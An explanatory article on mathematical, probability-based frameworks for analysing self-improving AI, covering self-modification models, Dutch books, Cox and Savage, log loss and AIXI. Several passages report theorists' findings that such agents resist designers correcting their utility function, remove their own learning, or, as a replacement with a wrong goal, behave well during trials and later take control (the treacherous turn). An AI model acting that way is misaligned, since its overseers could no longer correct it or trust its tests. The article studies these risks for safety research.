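# Probability-Based Mathematical Frameworks for Analysing Self-Improving AI

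## What does it mean to analyse a self-improving AI mathematically?

A self-improving AI is a computer system that becomes more capable by rewriting its own program or by building another system to take over its work. A system that does this without human help is still hypothetical, although AI companies already use their existing models to help build new ones. The hypothetical case interests theorists because the designers would write only the first version, and each version would then choose the next. Tests on the first version would not settle whether the tenth will still pursue the original goal, so the designers need an argument that covers programs nobody has seen yet.

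Several research programmes try to provide such arguments in the form of theorems. Most start from probability theory and extend it, because the standard theory applies to a reasoner that knows every logical consequence of its beliefs, has the truth among its hypotheses, stands outside the world it reasons about and always learns in the same way. A program that rewrites itself can break all four conditions. The extensions are hard to understand without the standard theory, but it has only a few parts.

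### The agent and its environment

The basic model comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a program learns from the rewards its actions bring. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, adapted it to programs that can change themselves. In a simplified form of their notation, time runs in steps. At step $t$ the agent takes an action $a_t$, and the environment, meaning everything outside the agent, returns a percept $e_t$. For a program that plans delivery routes, the action is a day's route and the percept is the report of which parcels arrived on time. The record of all this up to step $t$ is the history:

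$$h_t = a_1 e_1 a_2 e_2 \dots a_{t-1} e_{t-1}$$

A policy is a rule that assigns an action to every situation the agent may observe. Since the history contains everything the agent has observed, a policy is a function from histories to actions:

$$\pi(h_t) = a_t$$

Under this definition, ordinary learning does not count as self-modification. A route planner that learns which roads are congested at noon will answer the same order differently in March and in May because its history differs, but it follows a single policy throughout. Everitt and colleagues make this point about Q-learning, a standard algorithm that keeps revising its estimates of how good each action is.

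The agent does not know how the environment works. It has a belief, which gives a probability to each possible percept after a given history and action:

$$\rho(e_t \mid h_t a_t)$$

The bar means "given", and the general definition of a conditional probability is

$$P(B \mid A) = \frac{P(A \wedge B)}{P(A)}$$

The fraction has no value when $P(A)=0$. That looks like a technicality, but Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, point out that an agent certain it will not take some action then cannot work out what the action would have led to. Rearranging the same definition gives Bayes' rule, which turns the probability of a hypothesis $H$ before some evidence $E$ (the prior) into its probability afterwards:

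$$P(H \mid E) = \frac{P(E \mid H)\,P(H)}{P(E)}$$

What remains is the goal. A utility function $u$ gives each history a number between 0 and 1, higher for better, and the agent's total utility is a sum over time in which a discount factor $\gamma$, somewhere between 0 and 1, makes later steps count for less:

$$\sum_{t} \gamma^{t-1} u(h_t)$$

The choice of 0 and 1 as end points is a convention. One can multiply all utilities by a positive number, or shift them all by the same amount, without changing which action comes out best. And because the agent is unsure what will happen, it can only compare averages. The expected utility of an action is the utility of each possible outcome $x$, weighted by its probability:

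$$\mathbb{E}[u \mid a] = \sum_x P(x \mid a)\,u(x)$$

When researchers in this field write that an agent "wants" or "prefers" something, they mean that this option has the higher expected utility for the agent, and they are making no claim about the machine's inner life.

### Rewriting oneself and building a successor

So far the agent's actions affect only the environment. A self-modification is an action by which an agent changes its own later policy, goals, beliefs or way of learning. Everitt and colleagues bring it into the model by splitting every action in two:

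$$a_t = (\check{a}_t, \pi_{t+1})$$

The first part, $\check{a}_t$, acts on the world. The second names the policy $\pi_{t+1}$ that will choose the next action, so the agent modifies itself whenever it picks a policy different from $\pi_t$. The agent chooses among names for policies, such as program texts, because it cannot choose directly among all policies. If it could, each policy would be a function whose possible outputs include every policy, and there are always more such functions than there are policies. Some policies therefore have no name, and the agent can never adopt them. In a second version of the model, the agent picks a new utility function $u_{t+1}$, which changes its behaviour. The belief $\rho$ stays fixed in both versions.

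The successor is the agent that acts after a self-modification, or a new agent that the first one builds. A route planner, for example, might overwrite its own code, or it might start a second program on another server and shut itself down. The model represents both events as $\pi_{t+1}$, which is whatever chooses the next action, and the difference between them doesn't affect whether the parcels arrive. Demski and Garrabrant reach the same conclusion by a different argument. They argue that when an agent is part of the world, its present actions shape its future self just as they shape the rest of its environment, so there is "no deep difference" between building a successor that shares its goals and keeping its own goals the same.

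Treating self-modification as building a new agent works only up to a point. A program that edits a few lines of its own code keeps its goal without having to state it, but a program that builds a new agent from scratch must somehow give that agent the goal. Demski and Garrabrant call this the problem of value loading and note that building another agent raises it more directly. The original program may also keep running alongside its successor, which leaves two agents to reason about.

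### What the theorems try to establish

In one family of results, an agent that could replace its utility function chooses not to. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) gives an early example, proving that a certain agent will not choose to modify its utility function if it modifies itself only for a strict gain. Everitt and colleagues later removed that condition. The reasoning is that a successor with a different goal would do less to achieve the present goal, so the change is a loss by the present goal's standard. This holds even if the goal is a bad one. Everitt and colleagues add that the agent will resist if its designers want to correct a mistake in the first utility function.

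Trust is a separate matter, because a successor can share its predecessor's goal and still reason so badly that the predecessor would do better to rewrite it. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, define the term without any appeal to feeling: an earlier agent trusts a later one if, given the opportunity, it does not prefer to modify it. One has to say which modifications are on offer. For a set $M$ of them, trust means

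$$\mathbb{E}[u \mid \text{leave the later agent alone}] \ge \mathbb{E}[u \mid m] \quad \text{for every } m \in M$$

Researchers say a set of properties "tiles" when it persists through an agent's life on this basis. The expectations belong to the earlier agent, so its trust can be misplaced.

An agent could also keep its goal and trust its successors but stop learning. A theorem about learning has to rule this out by showing that the agent still corrects its errors as evidence comes in, however it has modified itself. Keeping a goal can conflict with learning. Suppose the designers intend the utility function to change as the agent finds out what they want. Everitt and colleagues observe that an agent that judges the future by its present utility function then has a reason to modify itself so that it no longer learns. The agent may similarly remove exploration, the practice of trying actions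 that look inferior in order to find out more, because exploration usually lowers expected utility.

The last question is how well the agent performs. Everitt and colleagues define performance as the expected total of the *original* utility function, along histories in which every self-modification has its real effect on later behaviour. They calculate this expectation using the agent's own belief $\rho$, which leaves open how well the agent performs if $\rho$ is wrong. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (2020) distinguishes the agent's belief from the correct one, which seems a better starting point for anyone who cares about what actually happens to the parcels.

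### Whether to switch: an example with numbers

Suppose the route planner completes a day's deliveries on time with probability 0.7. A developer offers it a replacement that succeeds with probability 0.9 if it has the right goal. There is a 5% chance that the replacement has a different goal, such as keeping the vans' mileage low regardless of whether the parcels are delivered. The planner scores a successful day as 1, a failed day as 0, and a day under a replacement with the wrong goal as $-C$, where $C$ measures the harm from the wrong goal.

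Keeping the present program is worth 0.7. To value the switch, the planner splits it into cases and weights each by its probability:

$$0.95 \times 0.9 + 0.05 \times (-C) = 0.855 - 0.05\,C$$

If $C = 1$, so that a day under the wrong goal cancels one good day, switching is worth 0.805 and the planner should switch. If $C = 10$, switching is worth 0.355 and the planner should not switch. The two options are equal at $C = 3.1$. The gain in skill is the same in every case, so the decision depends on how much harm a wrong goal would do.

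Evidence can change it. Let the planner first run the replacement on trial orders, and assume that a replacement with the right goal always passes while one with the wrong goal passes one time in five. After a pass, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(\text{wrong goal} \mid \text{pass}) = \frac{0.2 \times 0.05}{0.2 \times 0.05 + 1 \times 0.95} \approx 0.0104$$

With the risk down from 5% to about 1%, switching is worth roughly 0.79 even at $C = 10$, and the planner should now accept. But this result depends on the assumption that a replacement with the wrong goal passes the trial only one time in five. If it can recognise a trial and behave well until it is over, it passes every time. A pass is then equally likely under both hypotheses, and the risk stays at 5%. Demski and Garrabrant discuss this possibility for trained AI systems, which might behave as intended during training while planning to take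 control later. The philosopher Nick Bostrom named it the treacherous turn.

The minus sign in front of $C$ reflects the planner's present goal. A day of low mileage might be a complete success under the replacement's goal, and a planner that used that goal to judge the switch would value it at $0.95 \times 0.9 + 0.05 \times 1 = 0.905$ and always accept, however many parcels went astray.

The planner also needs a source for the figures 0.9 and 5%. A track record or a careful reading of the code might supply them if the replacement is no cleverer than the planner, but in self-improvement the successor is cleverer. In an abstract published in *New report* (2015) by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an organisation behind much of this work, Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares state that an agent able to predict its successor's actions in detail would already be as smart as the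 successor. The agent must therefore reason about the successor in abstract terms, which they call the Vingean principle. They argue that the usual framework of expected utility maximisation fails to represent this.

Demski and Garrabrant trace the failure to logical omniscience, the assumption that a reasoner knows every logical consequence of what it believes. Under that assumption, a reasoner that knows its future self will act rationally also knows which policy that self will follow. The planner in the example needs a justified estimate of how good the replacement's decisions will be without knowing what they are, which is weaker than knowing the policy and harder to formalise. The arithmetic above is easy because it takes that estimate as given.

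It also covers only one replacement. If each of twenty successive replacements has an independent 5% chance of changing the goal, the chance that all twenty keep the original is $0.95^{20}$, or about 36%. A risk that looks tolerable for one replacement can become unacceptable over many, which is a good reason to look for proofs about the whole sequence.

### From an idealised agent to a real program

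The agent that Everitt and colleagues study can modify itself in any way at any moment, knows what each modification will do, and always chooses the best available action. No real program meets all of these assumptions, and how much that matters depends on which one fails.

The assumption that the agent has unlimited power to self-modify is the least troubling of these assumptions. If an agent that can make any change to itself has no reason to make a damaging one, then an agent with fewer options has no reason to either, as long as it can still leave itself unchanged. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* makes the same worst-case assumption for this reason, although it drops the assumption of perfect rationality.

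A real program would have to learn what a modification will do, and Everitt and colleagues name this learning as an important next step for the theory. Until it has learned this, the program may underestimate the damage a rewrite will do and go ahead with it. That would not contradict the theorem, which does not apply to such a program.

Even when its assumptions hold, the goal-keeping theorem of Everitt and colleagues covers only the actions the agent actually takes, so a later policy may behave badly in situations the agent never expects to reach. *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019) examines a similar agent and stresses that an incentive to preserve the reward function, which serves as the utility function, does not absolutely guarantee that the agent will preserve it. The incentive arises because a successor with a different goal scores lower once it starts to act differently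 from one with the original goal. The paper includes simulations in which the agent fails to preserve the function.

Negative results about perfect reasoners probably apply to real programs better than positive results do. If a design gives even a perfect reasoner an incentive to rewrite its goal into an easier one, better reasoning will not fix the flaw, so designers have reason to avoid that design. A weak program with the same flaw might run for years without discovering the rewrite, so the proof shows that the flaw exists but not when, or whether, its effects will appear.

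Applying any of these theorems also requires finding the utility function in the program. A hand-written route planner may have a line of code for it. A neural network's behaviour comes from billions of numbers set by training, and usually none of them is labelled as the goal, so the claim that the network acts like a maximiser of a particular utility function needs separate evidence. Demski and colleagues write that their theorems "have a long way to go" before they yield significant practical advice, and the formalism behind them allows only self-modifications that are certain to work.

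## Why do theory and experiment both start from probability?

The route planner gave its replacement a 5% chance of having the wrong goal. It could instead have stored its doubt as a score out of ten or a list of things that might go wrong. Theorists defend probability with arguments about what happens to a reasoner whose numbers don't follow the rules of probability. Experimenters use it for the more practical reason that the language models they study already output probabilities.

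### Bets that lose whatever happens

The best-known argument goes back to Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti in the 1920s, who treated a degree of belief as a price. An agent that believes a claim to degree 0.4 should regard 40 cents as fair for a ticket that pays a dollar if the claim is true, and should be equally willing to buy or sell the ticket at that price.

Suppose the planner assigns probability 0.2 to the van being late because of traffic, 0.1 to it being late because of a breakdown, and 0.4 to it being late because of one or the other. If the two causes cannot occur together, the last probability should be 0.3. A bookmaker who notices this sells the planner a ticket that covers both causes for 40 cents, and buys from it a ticket on traffic for 20 cents and a ticket on a breakdown for 10 cents.

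| What happens | Combined ticket | Traffic ticket | Breakdown ticket | Planner's total (cents) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late, traffic | +60 | −80 | +10 | −10 |
| Late, breakdown | +60 | +20 | −90 | −10 |
| On time | −40 | +20 | +10 | −10 |

Philosophers call this a Dutch book, and the bookmaker can make one without knowing anything about traffic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* shows how to make a similar one against an agent who violates any of the axioms of probability: degrees of belief lie between 0 and 1, tautologies get 1, and the probability that one of two incompatible statements is true is the sum of their probabilities. In 1955, John Kemeny and R. Sherman Lehman proved the converse, that if an agent's prices obey the axioms, no finite set of bets at those prices guarantees it a loss.

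*Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) measures incoherence by the size of the best Dutch book. This measure is zero exactly when the numbers fit some probability distribution. The planner loses 10 cents on three bets with one-dollar stakes, so its score is about 3.3 cents per dollar staked.

David Lewis gave a related argument about learning. Suppose the planner gives snow a probability of 0.5 and a late van a probability of 0.8 if it snows, but its program will set the probability of a late van to only 0.6 once snow has fallen. The bookmaker sells it two tickets. The first costs 80 cents and pays a dollar if the van is late, with a refund if there is no snow. The second costs 10 cents and pays 20 cents if it snows. If it snows, the bookmaker buys the first ticket back for 60 cents, so the planner loses 20 cents on that ticket and gains 10 on the other, for a net loss of 10 cents. If it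 doesn't snow, the planner gets its 80 cents back but still loses the 10 cents it paid for the second ticket. If the planner updated by Bayes' rule, its probability of a late van after snow would be 0.8, and the bookmaker could not guarantee it a loss this way.

The obvious objection is that an agent can decline to bet. The agent might also meet a bookmaker who takes the other side of every bet, giving the agent a sure gain, which the philosopher Alan Hájek calls a Czech book. Bets that are fair individually may also be unacceptable together. Someone with four dollars who needs two for the bus might accept either of two bets that cost two dollars each, but not both.

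Ramsey's defenders reply that the bets only illustrate a fault that exists without them. In the example, the combined ticket pays the same as the two separate tickets together, yet the planner values the combined ticket at 40 cents and the other two at 30. Its decisions will therefore depend on how the options are described. That seems a defect in a program that makes decisions by expected utility, even if no bookmaker exploits it. This conclusion is weaker than "incoherent agents are irrational", and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy accepts only the weaker one, under idealised assumptions about how beliefs guide choices.

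### Cox and Savage

The physicist Richard Cox tried in 1946 to derive probability without any bets. He assumed that a degree of belief is a real number, that belief in "not $V$" depends only on belief in $V$, and that belief in "$V$ and $W$" depends only on belief in $V$ and belief in $W$ given $V$. For some functions $S$ and $F$, then,

$$\mathrm{Bel}(\text{not } V \mid U) = S(\mathrm{Bel}(V \mid U))$$

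$$\mathrm{Bel}(V \text{ and } W \mid U) = F(\mathrm{Bel}(W \mid V \text{ and } U),\ \mathrm{Bel}(V \mid U))$$

Probability theory uses $S(x) = 1-x$ and $F(x,y) = xy$. To see why $F$ should be multiplication, take a chain of three events: a worker loads the parcel, the van leaves, and the parcel arrives. One can combine the first two and then add the last, or start from the other end, and the answer should be the same:

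$$F(x, F(y,z)) = F(F(x,y), z)$$

Cox showed that if this holds for all values, and $F$ is smooth enough, then $F$ is multiplication after a change of scale. Beliefs that meet his requirements would then be probabilities on a different scale, much as Fahrenheit and Celsius are different scales for temperature.

Without the smoothness condition, the equation would also allow a rule that takes the smaller of two numbers. Under that rule, a chain of ten steps, each believed to degree 0.9, would itself be believed to degree 0.9, whereas multiplication gives 0.35.

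In *Cox's Theorem Revisited*, Halpern points out another gap. The argument about chains establishes the equation only for numbers that occur among the agent's actual beliefs, and an agent that considers finitely many situations has finitely many of those. He constructed a finite example with very smooth $S$ and $F$ that cannot be rescaled into probability. Adding imaginary coin tosses until the beliefs come close to every value between 0 and 1 closes the gap, though Halpern objects that this introduces events nobody wanted to consider. For a computer program, that seems a minor drawback. The assumption that each belief is a single number is harder to accept, since it means that any two beliefs can be ranked. Theories of credal sets drop this assumption.

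The statistician Leonard Savage started from choices instead. In his 1954 system, an act is a function that assigns a consequence to every possible state of the world. Pawitan and Lee (2021), in *On rereading Savage*, explain his central axiom, the sure-thing principle, with a horse race. Suppose someone would rather have 100 dollars if horse A wins than 100 dollars if horse B wins. If both offers also pay 100 dollars when horse C wins, the preference must stay the same, because the addition is the same on both sides.

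Other axioms require that the agent can compare any two acts, that its preferences are transitive, and that its ranking of prizes does not depend on which state occurs. Savage derived from seven axioms both a probability for each event and a utility for each consequence, such that the agent always prefers the act with the higher expected utility. Roughly, an agent that would rather stake a prize on horse A winning than on a fair coin landing heads gives A a probability above one half, and comparisons with longer runs of tosses narrow the figure down. These numbers describe the agent's choices, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory* points out that they need not be what the agent believes.

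Writers on AI safety have often drawn a stronger conclusion, that an agent which does not maximise expected utility will end up worse off by its own standards. *There are no coherence theorems* traces this claim to a 2007 paper by Steve Omohundro on self-improving AI and argues that no theorem supports it. Savage's theorem does not involve losses. The Dutch-book theorem does, but it constrains only beliefs, so an agent with perfect probabilities can still have preferences that no utility function fits.

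Much of the dispute is over completeness, the axiom that an agent can compare any two options. Someone may have no preference between a Fabergé egg and a lost wedding album, and still have none when a dollar is added to the egg. This is a gap in their preferences rather than exact indifference, which would make them prefer the egg with the dollar. Someone with this gap could trade the egg and the dollar for the album, then the album for the egg alone, and end up a dollar poorer. Johan Gustafsson, in *Money-Pump Arguments*, uses trades like these to argue that rationality requires completeness. *There are no coherence theorems* answers that an agent can avoid the loss, without ever acting against its preferences, by adopting a policy of never choosing an option worse than one it has already turned down.

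If such an agent has in effect acquired the missing preference, its preferences depend on what it has turned down before, and an ordinary utility function over eggs and albums does not represent that. These theorems do not prove that self-improvement pushes agents towards expected utility, though it may well do so.

### An agent that is certain it will succeed

In *Bayesian Orgulity*, Belot (2013) argues that Bayesian agents are too confident that they will learn the truth. By Lévy's Upward Theorem, an agent that updates by Bayes' rule gives probability 1 to its beliefs converging on the truth as observations accumulate. Bayesians usually count this result as a strength.

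Suppose a successor's log records a 1 for each day with an error and a 0 for each day without, and an agent assigns a probability to the errors eventually stopping for good. Any finite log is compatible with the errors stopping or not, so it seems reasonable for the agent to stay open-minded. For Belot, this means that after any log so far, some continuation would bring the probability to at least one half and another would bring it below. But then one can build a log that alternates between the two kinds of continuation forever, so that the probability keeps crossing one half and never settles. Belot proves that the logs on which the agent succeeds form a "meagre" set, which is negligible in a topological sense that doesn't depend on anyone's probabilities, even though the agent is certain that its log is in that set.

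Simon Huttegger replies in *Bayesian Convergence to the Truth and the Metaphysics of Possible Worlds* (2015) that the worry largely disappears for a large but finite number of observations. Others doubt that a meagre set is negligible in any sense that should affect beliefs. Zaffora Blando (2024) supports them with an example in *Pride and Probability*. The sequences of tosses in which heads comes up half the time in the long run also form a meagre set, yet hardly anyone thinks it arrogant to expect a fair coin to produce one. She also proves that an agent that rules out no finite sequence in advance converges to the truth on every possible sequence, provided that finitely many observations can fix the quantity in question to any desired precision.

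The objection seems weak as a charge of irrationality, but it is a useful warning about self-improving agents. The probability of 1 comes from the agent's own prior, so designers cannot cite it as evidence that the agent will learn the truth about its successor.

### Why log loss rewards honesty

Experimenters rarely appeal to any of these arguments. A language model is a neural network that takes a piece of text and outputs a probability for each possible next token (a word or part of a word). During the main phase of training, an algorithm adjusts the network to reduce its log loss. If the network gave probability $p$ to the token that actually came next, the loss is $-\log_2 p$ bits. A probability of 1/2 gives a loss of one bit, and a probability of 1/8 gives a loss of three.

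The logarithm makes honesty the best policy. Suppose vans arrive on time with probability 0.7 and a forecaster reports $q$. Its expected loss is

$$-0.7 \log_2 q - 0.3 \log_2 (1-q)$$

| Reported probability | Expected loss (bits) |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 1.000 |
| 0.70 | 0.881 |
| 0.90 | 1.103 |
| 0.99 | 2.003 |

The average log loss is lowest when the forecaster reports 0.7. A simpler penalty of $1-p$ would reward exaggeration, since the average penalty would be 0.42 for an honest report and only 0.30 for a report of complete certainty. In general, if the true probabilities are $p_i$ and the forecaster reports $q_i$, the average extra log loss is $\sum_i p_i \log_2 (p_i/q_i)$, which is never negative and is zero only when the two agree.

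Log loss also measures how well a model can compress text. The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so the text's loss is the sum of the tokens' losses. If four tokens get probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/2, the text has probability 1/128 and a total loss of 7 bits. A technique called arithmetic coding can store the text in about 7 bits, so a model that predicts the text better can also compress it more.

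Bayes' rule can also be written in terms of this loss. Suppose the planner considers two hypotheses, that vans are on time with probability 0.9 or with probability 0.5, and starts with equal belief in both. Over ten days, eight vans are on time. The 0.9 hypothesis has a total loss of 7.86 bits and the 0.5 hypothesis has 10. Bayes' rule multiplies each prior by $2^{-\text{loss}}$ and rescales the results to sum to 1, which gives the 0.9 hypothesis a probability of about 0.82. If the planner had forecast each day by averaging the two hypotheses, weighted by its current belief in each, its total loss would have been 8.56 bits.

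That is no accident. The average gives any sequence of observations at least the prior weight $w_i$ of hypothesis $i$ times the probability that hypothesis $i$ gives it, and so

$$\text{loss of the average} \le \text{loss of hypothesis } i + \log_2 \frac{1}{w_i}$$

With a prior of one half, a Bayesian never does more than one bit worse than the better hypothesis, however long the sequence.

Calibration is a separate test. A forecaster is calibrated if vans are on time on about 70% of the days when it gives them a 70% chance, and likewise for other probabilities. Suppose half of all days are dry, with vans on time 90% of the time, and half are snowy, with vans on time 50% of the time. A forecaster that gives a 70% chance every day is calibrated but of little use. One that gives 90% on dry days and 50% on snowy days is also calibrated, and its average loss is 0.73 bits instead of 0.88.

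### Comparing a theorem with a network

Because theorists and experimenters both use probabilities, they can check a theorem about beliefs against a real network. For example, a Bayesian cannot expect its own opinion to move in a particular direction. The planner gave a wrong goal a probability of 5% before the trial. A pass, which had probability 0.96, would lower this to about 1.04%. A failure, with probability 0.04, would raise it to 100%. The average is

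$$0.96 \times 0.0104 + 0.04 \times 1 \approx 0.05$$

which is where it started. Andrews reports that Kim and colleagues (2026) tested language models for a property of this kind, found violations, and reduced them with further training.

A language model can be incoherent even though its probabilities for the next token always add up to 1. Those probabilities form a coherent distribution over texts, but "Will it rain in Boston?" and "Will it stay dry in Boston?" are different texts, so a model can answer 60% to one and 55% to the other. Among the studies Andrews cites, Zhu and Griffiths (2024) found systematic incoherence in several families of models. Paleka and colleagues (2025) found it even in models that reason at length before answering, and the models with more consistent forecasts also tended to be more accurate.

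Low log loss therefore does not show that a network is a coherent Bayesian. Qiu and colleagues (2026), also cited by Andrews, found that language models failed to apply Bayes' rule correctly until further training on a Bayesian model's predictions improved them dramatically. Calibration does not show coherence either, because a model can be calibrated on many events and still be incoherent. Developers also then train their models on human ratings, which reward answers people like, so a calibrated model may not stay calibrated. All of these tests measure outputs, and finding out how a network produces them requires measurements inside it.

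Coherence alone would not make a model safe. Andrews stresses that a model could pass every coherence test and still have terrible beliefs and goals.

### Four assumptions a self-improving agent breaks

Ordinary Bayesian theory assumes logical omniscience, realizability, a reasoner separate from the world and a fixed way of learning. Human reasoners break these assumptions too, but self-improvement makes all four less plausible at once.

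The assumption of logical omniscience fails as soon as the planner has a replacement's program to read. Whether that program ever skips an address follows from its code, so a coherent planner that has read the code must immediately give the answer a probability of 0 or 1. A real planner has not done the calculation, and 0.9 may be the most sensible figure it has. The planner violates the axioms even though it has only one figure, so it does not help to reply that incoherence means giving the same thing two different values. Even checking for coherence can be too much work, since thirty unrelated yes-or-no questions have more than a billion possible combinations of answers. Judging a reasoner with limited computing time by its bets requires a different standard.

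Realizability is the assumption that the true environment is among the hypotheses the agent considers. It fails for the planner that allows only for a daily success rate of 0.9 or 0.5 if the replacement in fact succeeds every weekday and fails every weekend. The weekly log loss is 7.40 bits under the 0.9 hypothesis and 7 bits under the 0.5 hypothesis, so after a year the evidence favours 0.5 by about two million to one. The planner becomes almost certain that each day is a coin toss, although the pattern is perfectly regular. A self-improving agent is likely to face this problem with its successors, since a program cleverer than the agent may not fit any hypothesis the agent can represent.

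In Savage's system, the agent's reasoning does not affect the state of the world. This assumption fails if a second copy of the planner uses the same roads. Suppose the copy works out the planner's forecast by running the same code, and sends enough vans to jam the north road whenever the forecast gives that road more than a 50% chance of being clear. If the planner forecasts a 90% chance, the road jams, and if it forecasts 20%, the road stays clear. More traffic data would not fix this, because the forecast is one of the causes of the traffic.

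Finally, the theory assumes that the agent updates by Bayes' rule at every step. The convergence theorems depend on this, and Lewis's bookmaker has to know in advance how the agent will update. But a self-improving agent can change its update rule. Suppose the planner saves memory by deleting every hypothesis with a probability below 2%, including the 1% chance that its replacement has the wrong goal. Because Bayes' rule multiplies the prior, the planner's probability of a wrong goal would then stay at zero even if parcels went astray every day for a year.

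## What would an ideal Bayesian agent do if it could rewrite itself?

A planner that deletes unlikely hypotheses may delete the true one, so an ideal Bayesian agent would start with as many hypotheses as possible and keep them all. In the 1960s Ray Solomonoff proposed using as hypotheses all computer programs that could have produced the observations, giving shorter ones more weight. Marcus Hutter added actions and rewards in 2000 and called the result AIXI. No computer can run AIXI, but it is the usual model of a perfectly rational agent with unlimited computing power. Several early models of self-modification are variations on it.

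### Solomonoff's prior

Each hypothesis is a program $q$ that takes the agent's actions as input and outputs percepts. If $|q|$ is the program's length in bits, its prior weight is $2^{-|q|}$, which is the chance of writing that program by tossing a coin for each bit. The weight of a history is the total weight of the programs that would have produced it:

$$\xi(h) = \sum_{q \text{ consistent with } h} 2^{-|q|}$$

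A 10-bit program gets a weight of 1/1024, and each additional bit halves the weight. Each program marks its own end, so no program is the beginning of another, and the weights add up to at most 1.

The planner that allowed only for success rates of 0.9 and 0.5 missed a successor that worked every weekday and failed every weekend. A few lines of code can print that pattern, so Solomonoff's prior includes it. If that program is 100 bits long, an argument that Ring and Orseau sketch in a footnote to *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* limits the number of wrong predictions to about 100. The predictor always chooses the percept with the most weight. When it is wrong, the programs that predicted the actual percept held at most half of the remaining weight, so at least half is eliminated. The true program is never eliminated, and after 100 errors there is no weight left for any other.

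Traffic is partly random, so the hypotheses must also include programs that output probabilities. The previous section's bound on log loss covers this case. Since the true program has a prior weight of $2^{-|q|}$, the average loses at most $|q|$ bits more than that program over all time. If each percept records only "on time" or "late", a standard inequality turns this into a bound on the gap between the forecast $\xi_t$ and the true probability $p_t$:

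$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} (\xi_t - p_t)^2\right] \le \frac{\ln 2}{2}\,|q| \approx 0.35\,|q|$$

The sum is finite even over infinitely many days, so the forecasts must converge on the truth, though this may take a long time. If the true program is 1,000 bits long, the bound allows forecasts that are off by 0.1 on almost 35,000 days, or 95 years.

A program's length also depends on the programming language, or more exactly on the choice of reference machine, as *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) notes. A program that translates one language into another has a fixed length, so changing the language adds at most that many bits to the bound. For a pure predictor, this increase is modest.

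### AIXI

AIXI uses the same prior to choose actions. Each percept $e_k$ now contains a reward $r_k$, and $m$ is the last step of the agent's life. At step $t$ it takes the action

$$a_t = \arg\max_{a_t} \sum_{e_t} \dots \max_{a_m} \sum_{e_m} (r_t + \dots + r_m) \sum_{q\,:\,q(a_1 \dots a_m) = e_1 \dots e_m} 2^{-|q|}$$

The formula is easiest to read from right to left. The last sum is the total weight of all programs that fit both the past and one imagined future. The bracket before it is the total reward in that future. Each earlier $\sum$ averages over what the environment might return, each $\max$ picks the best reply to it, and $\arg\max$ gives the next action that leads to the highest value.

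Suppose two programs fit everything AIXI has observed so far. In the 10-bit program, the north road is always clear and the south road is always jammed. In the 12-bit program, the reverse is true. The shorter program has four times the weight of the longer one, so AIXI gives them probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. Two days are left, and each day brings a reward of 1 on a clear road and 0 on a jammed one. AIXI will learn on the first day which road is clear, so it will get the reward on the second day whichever road it tries first. Going north first is therefore worth $0.8 \times 2 + 0.2 \times 1 = 1.8$, and going south first is worth $0.2 \times 2 + 0.8 \times 1 = 1.2$.

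Hutter proved that AIXI is optimal in several senses, but in 2015 he and Jan Leike showed that these results depend on the programming language far more than the prediction bound does. One can design a language whose shortest program describes a world where any departure from some fixed routine ends all rewards forever. AIXI would then follow the routine as long as it earned some reward, and would never collect the evidence against that belief. The prediction bound still holds, because it covers only forecasts for the actions AIXI takes.

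### What the computable versions give up

To calculate $\xi$ exactly, a computer would have to determine which programs will eventually output the right percepts and which will run forever without doing so. This is the halting problem, which no algorithm can solve for every program. A computer can approximate $\xi$ from below by running more and more programs for longer and longer, adding each program's weight when it produces the history, but it cannot calculate how far the total still is from $\xi$. AIXI is even harder to compute, because it must compare actions whose values it can only approximate in this way.

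Hutter's computable version of AIXI, AIXI*tl*, considers only programs of up to $l$ bits that take at most $t$ steps per decision. It does at least as well as any program within those limits that it can prove to be good. But there are more than $10^{30}$ programs of up to 100 bits, so even this version is far too slow to use.

A 2009 version called MC-AIXI is much more limited. Its hypotheses predict the next bit from a limited stretch of recent bits, so it cannot learn a pattern that depends on anything earlier. It also samples possible futures at random instead of examining all of them. It had some success at a form of Pac-Man in which the player sees only part of the maze.

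Neural networks offer a third route. According to *From AGI to ASI* (2026), training a large network to reduce its log loss could in principle approach Solomonoff's predictor, and search and planning could then be added on top, following the AIXI formula. This route loses the error bound, because nobody can determine the prior weight that a trained network in effect gives to any particular program.

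### Where AIXI's own code fits in

Even with unlimited computing power, AIXI does not correctly model changes to itself. Its formula calculates the value of an action by taking a $\max$ over the agent's choices at every later step. Suppose an AIXI route planner can send a command that replaces its decision code with code that leaves the vans parked. AIXI would evaluate that command as if it would still take the best possible action tomorrow.

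One of AIXI's hypotheses, that the vans stay parked after the command whatever the planner orders, could partly make up for this. It predicts the right percepts but attributes the fault to the vans. AIXI also cannot learn it by trial, because the program that runs after the command is no longer AIXI.

The hypotheses cannot contain the agent itself either, because they are all computable and AIXI is not. As *From AGI to ASI* points out, AIXI therefore cannot consider itself part of its environment. The hypotheses also cannot represent a second AIXI on the same roads. If there is one, the true environment is not among the hypotheses, and *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* notes that theorems no longer apply if they assume the hypotheses include the true environment. That paper extends the hypotheses to allow for such agents.

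AIXI's closest thing to a belief about its own death is an unintended result of its mathematics. Some of the programs it uses to model its environment stop producing output, so the probabilities of all possible next percepts add up to less than 1. *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2016) interprets the shortfall as AIXI's estimate of the probability that it will die. As AIXI survives, it learns to expect to keep surviving, but it may still assign a high probability to death after actions it does not take.

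In *Self-modification and mortality in artificial agents*, Orseau and Ring (2011) changed the model so that the agent can rewrite its code and the environment can read that code. They compared agents that seek rewards, a goal, correct predictions or new knowledge. One of their tests, the Simpleton Gambit, checks whether an agent will turn itself into a "simpleton", a program that always takes the same action.

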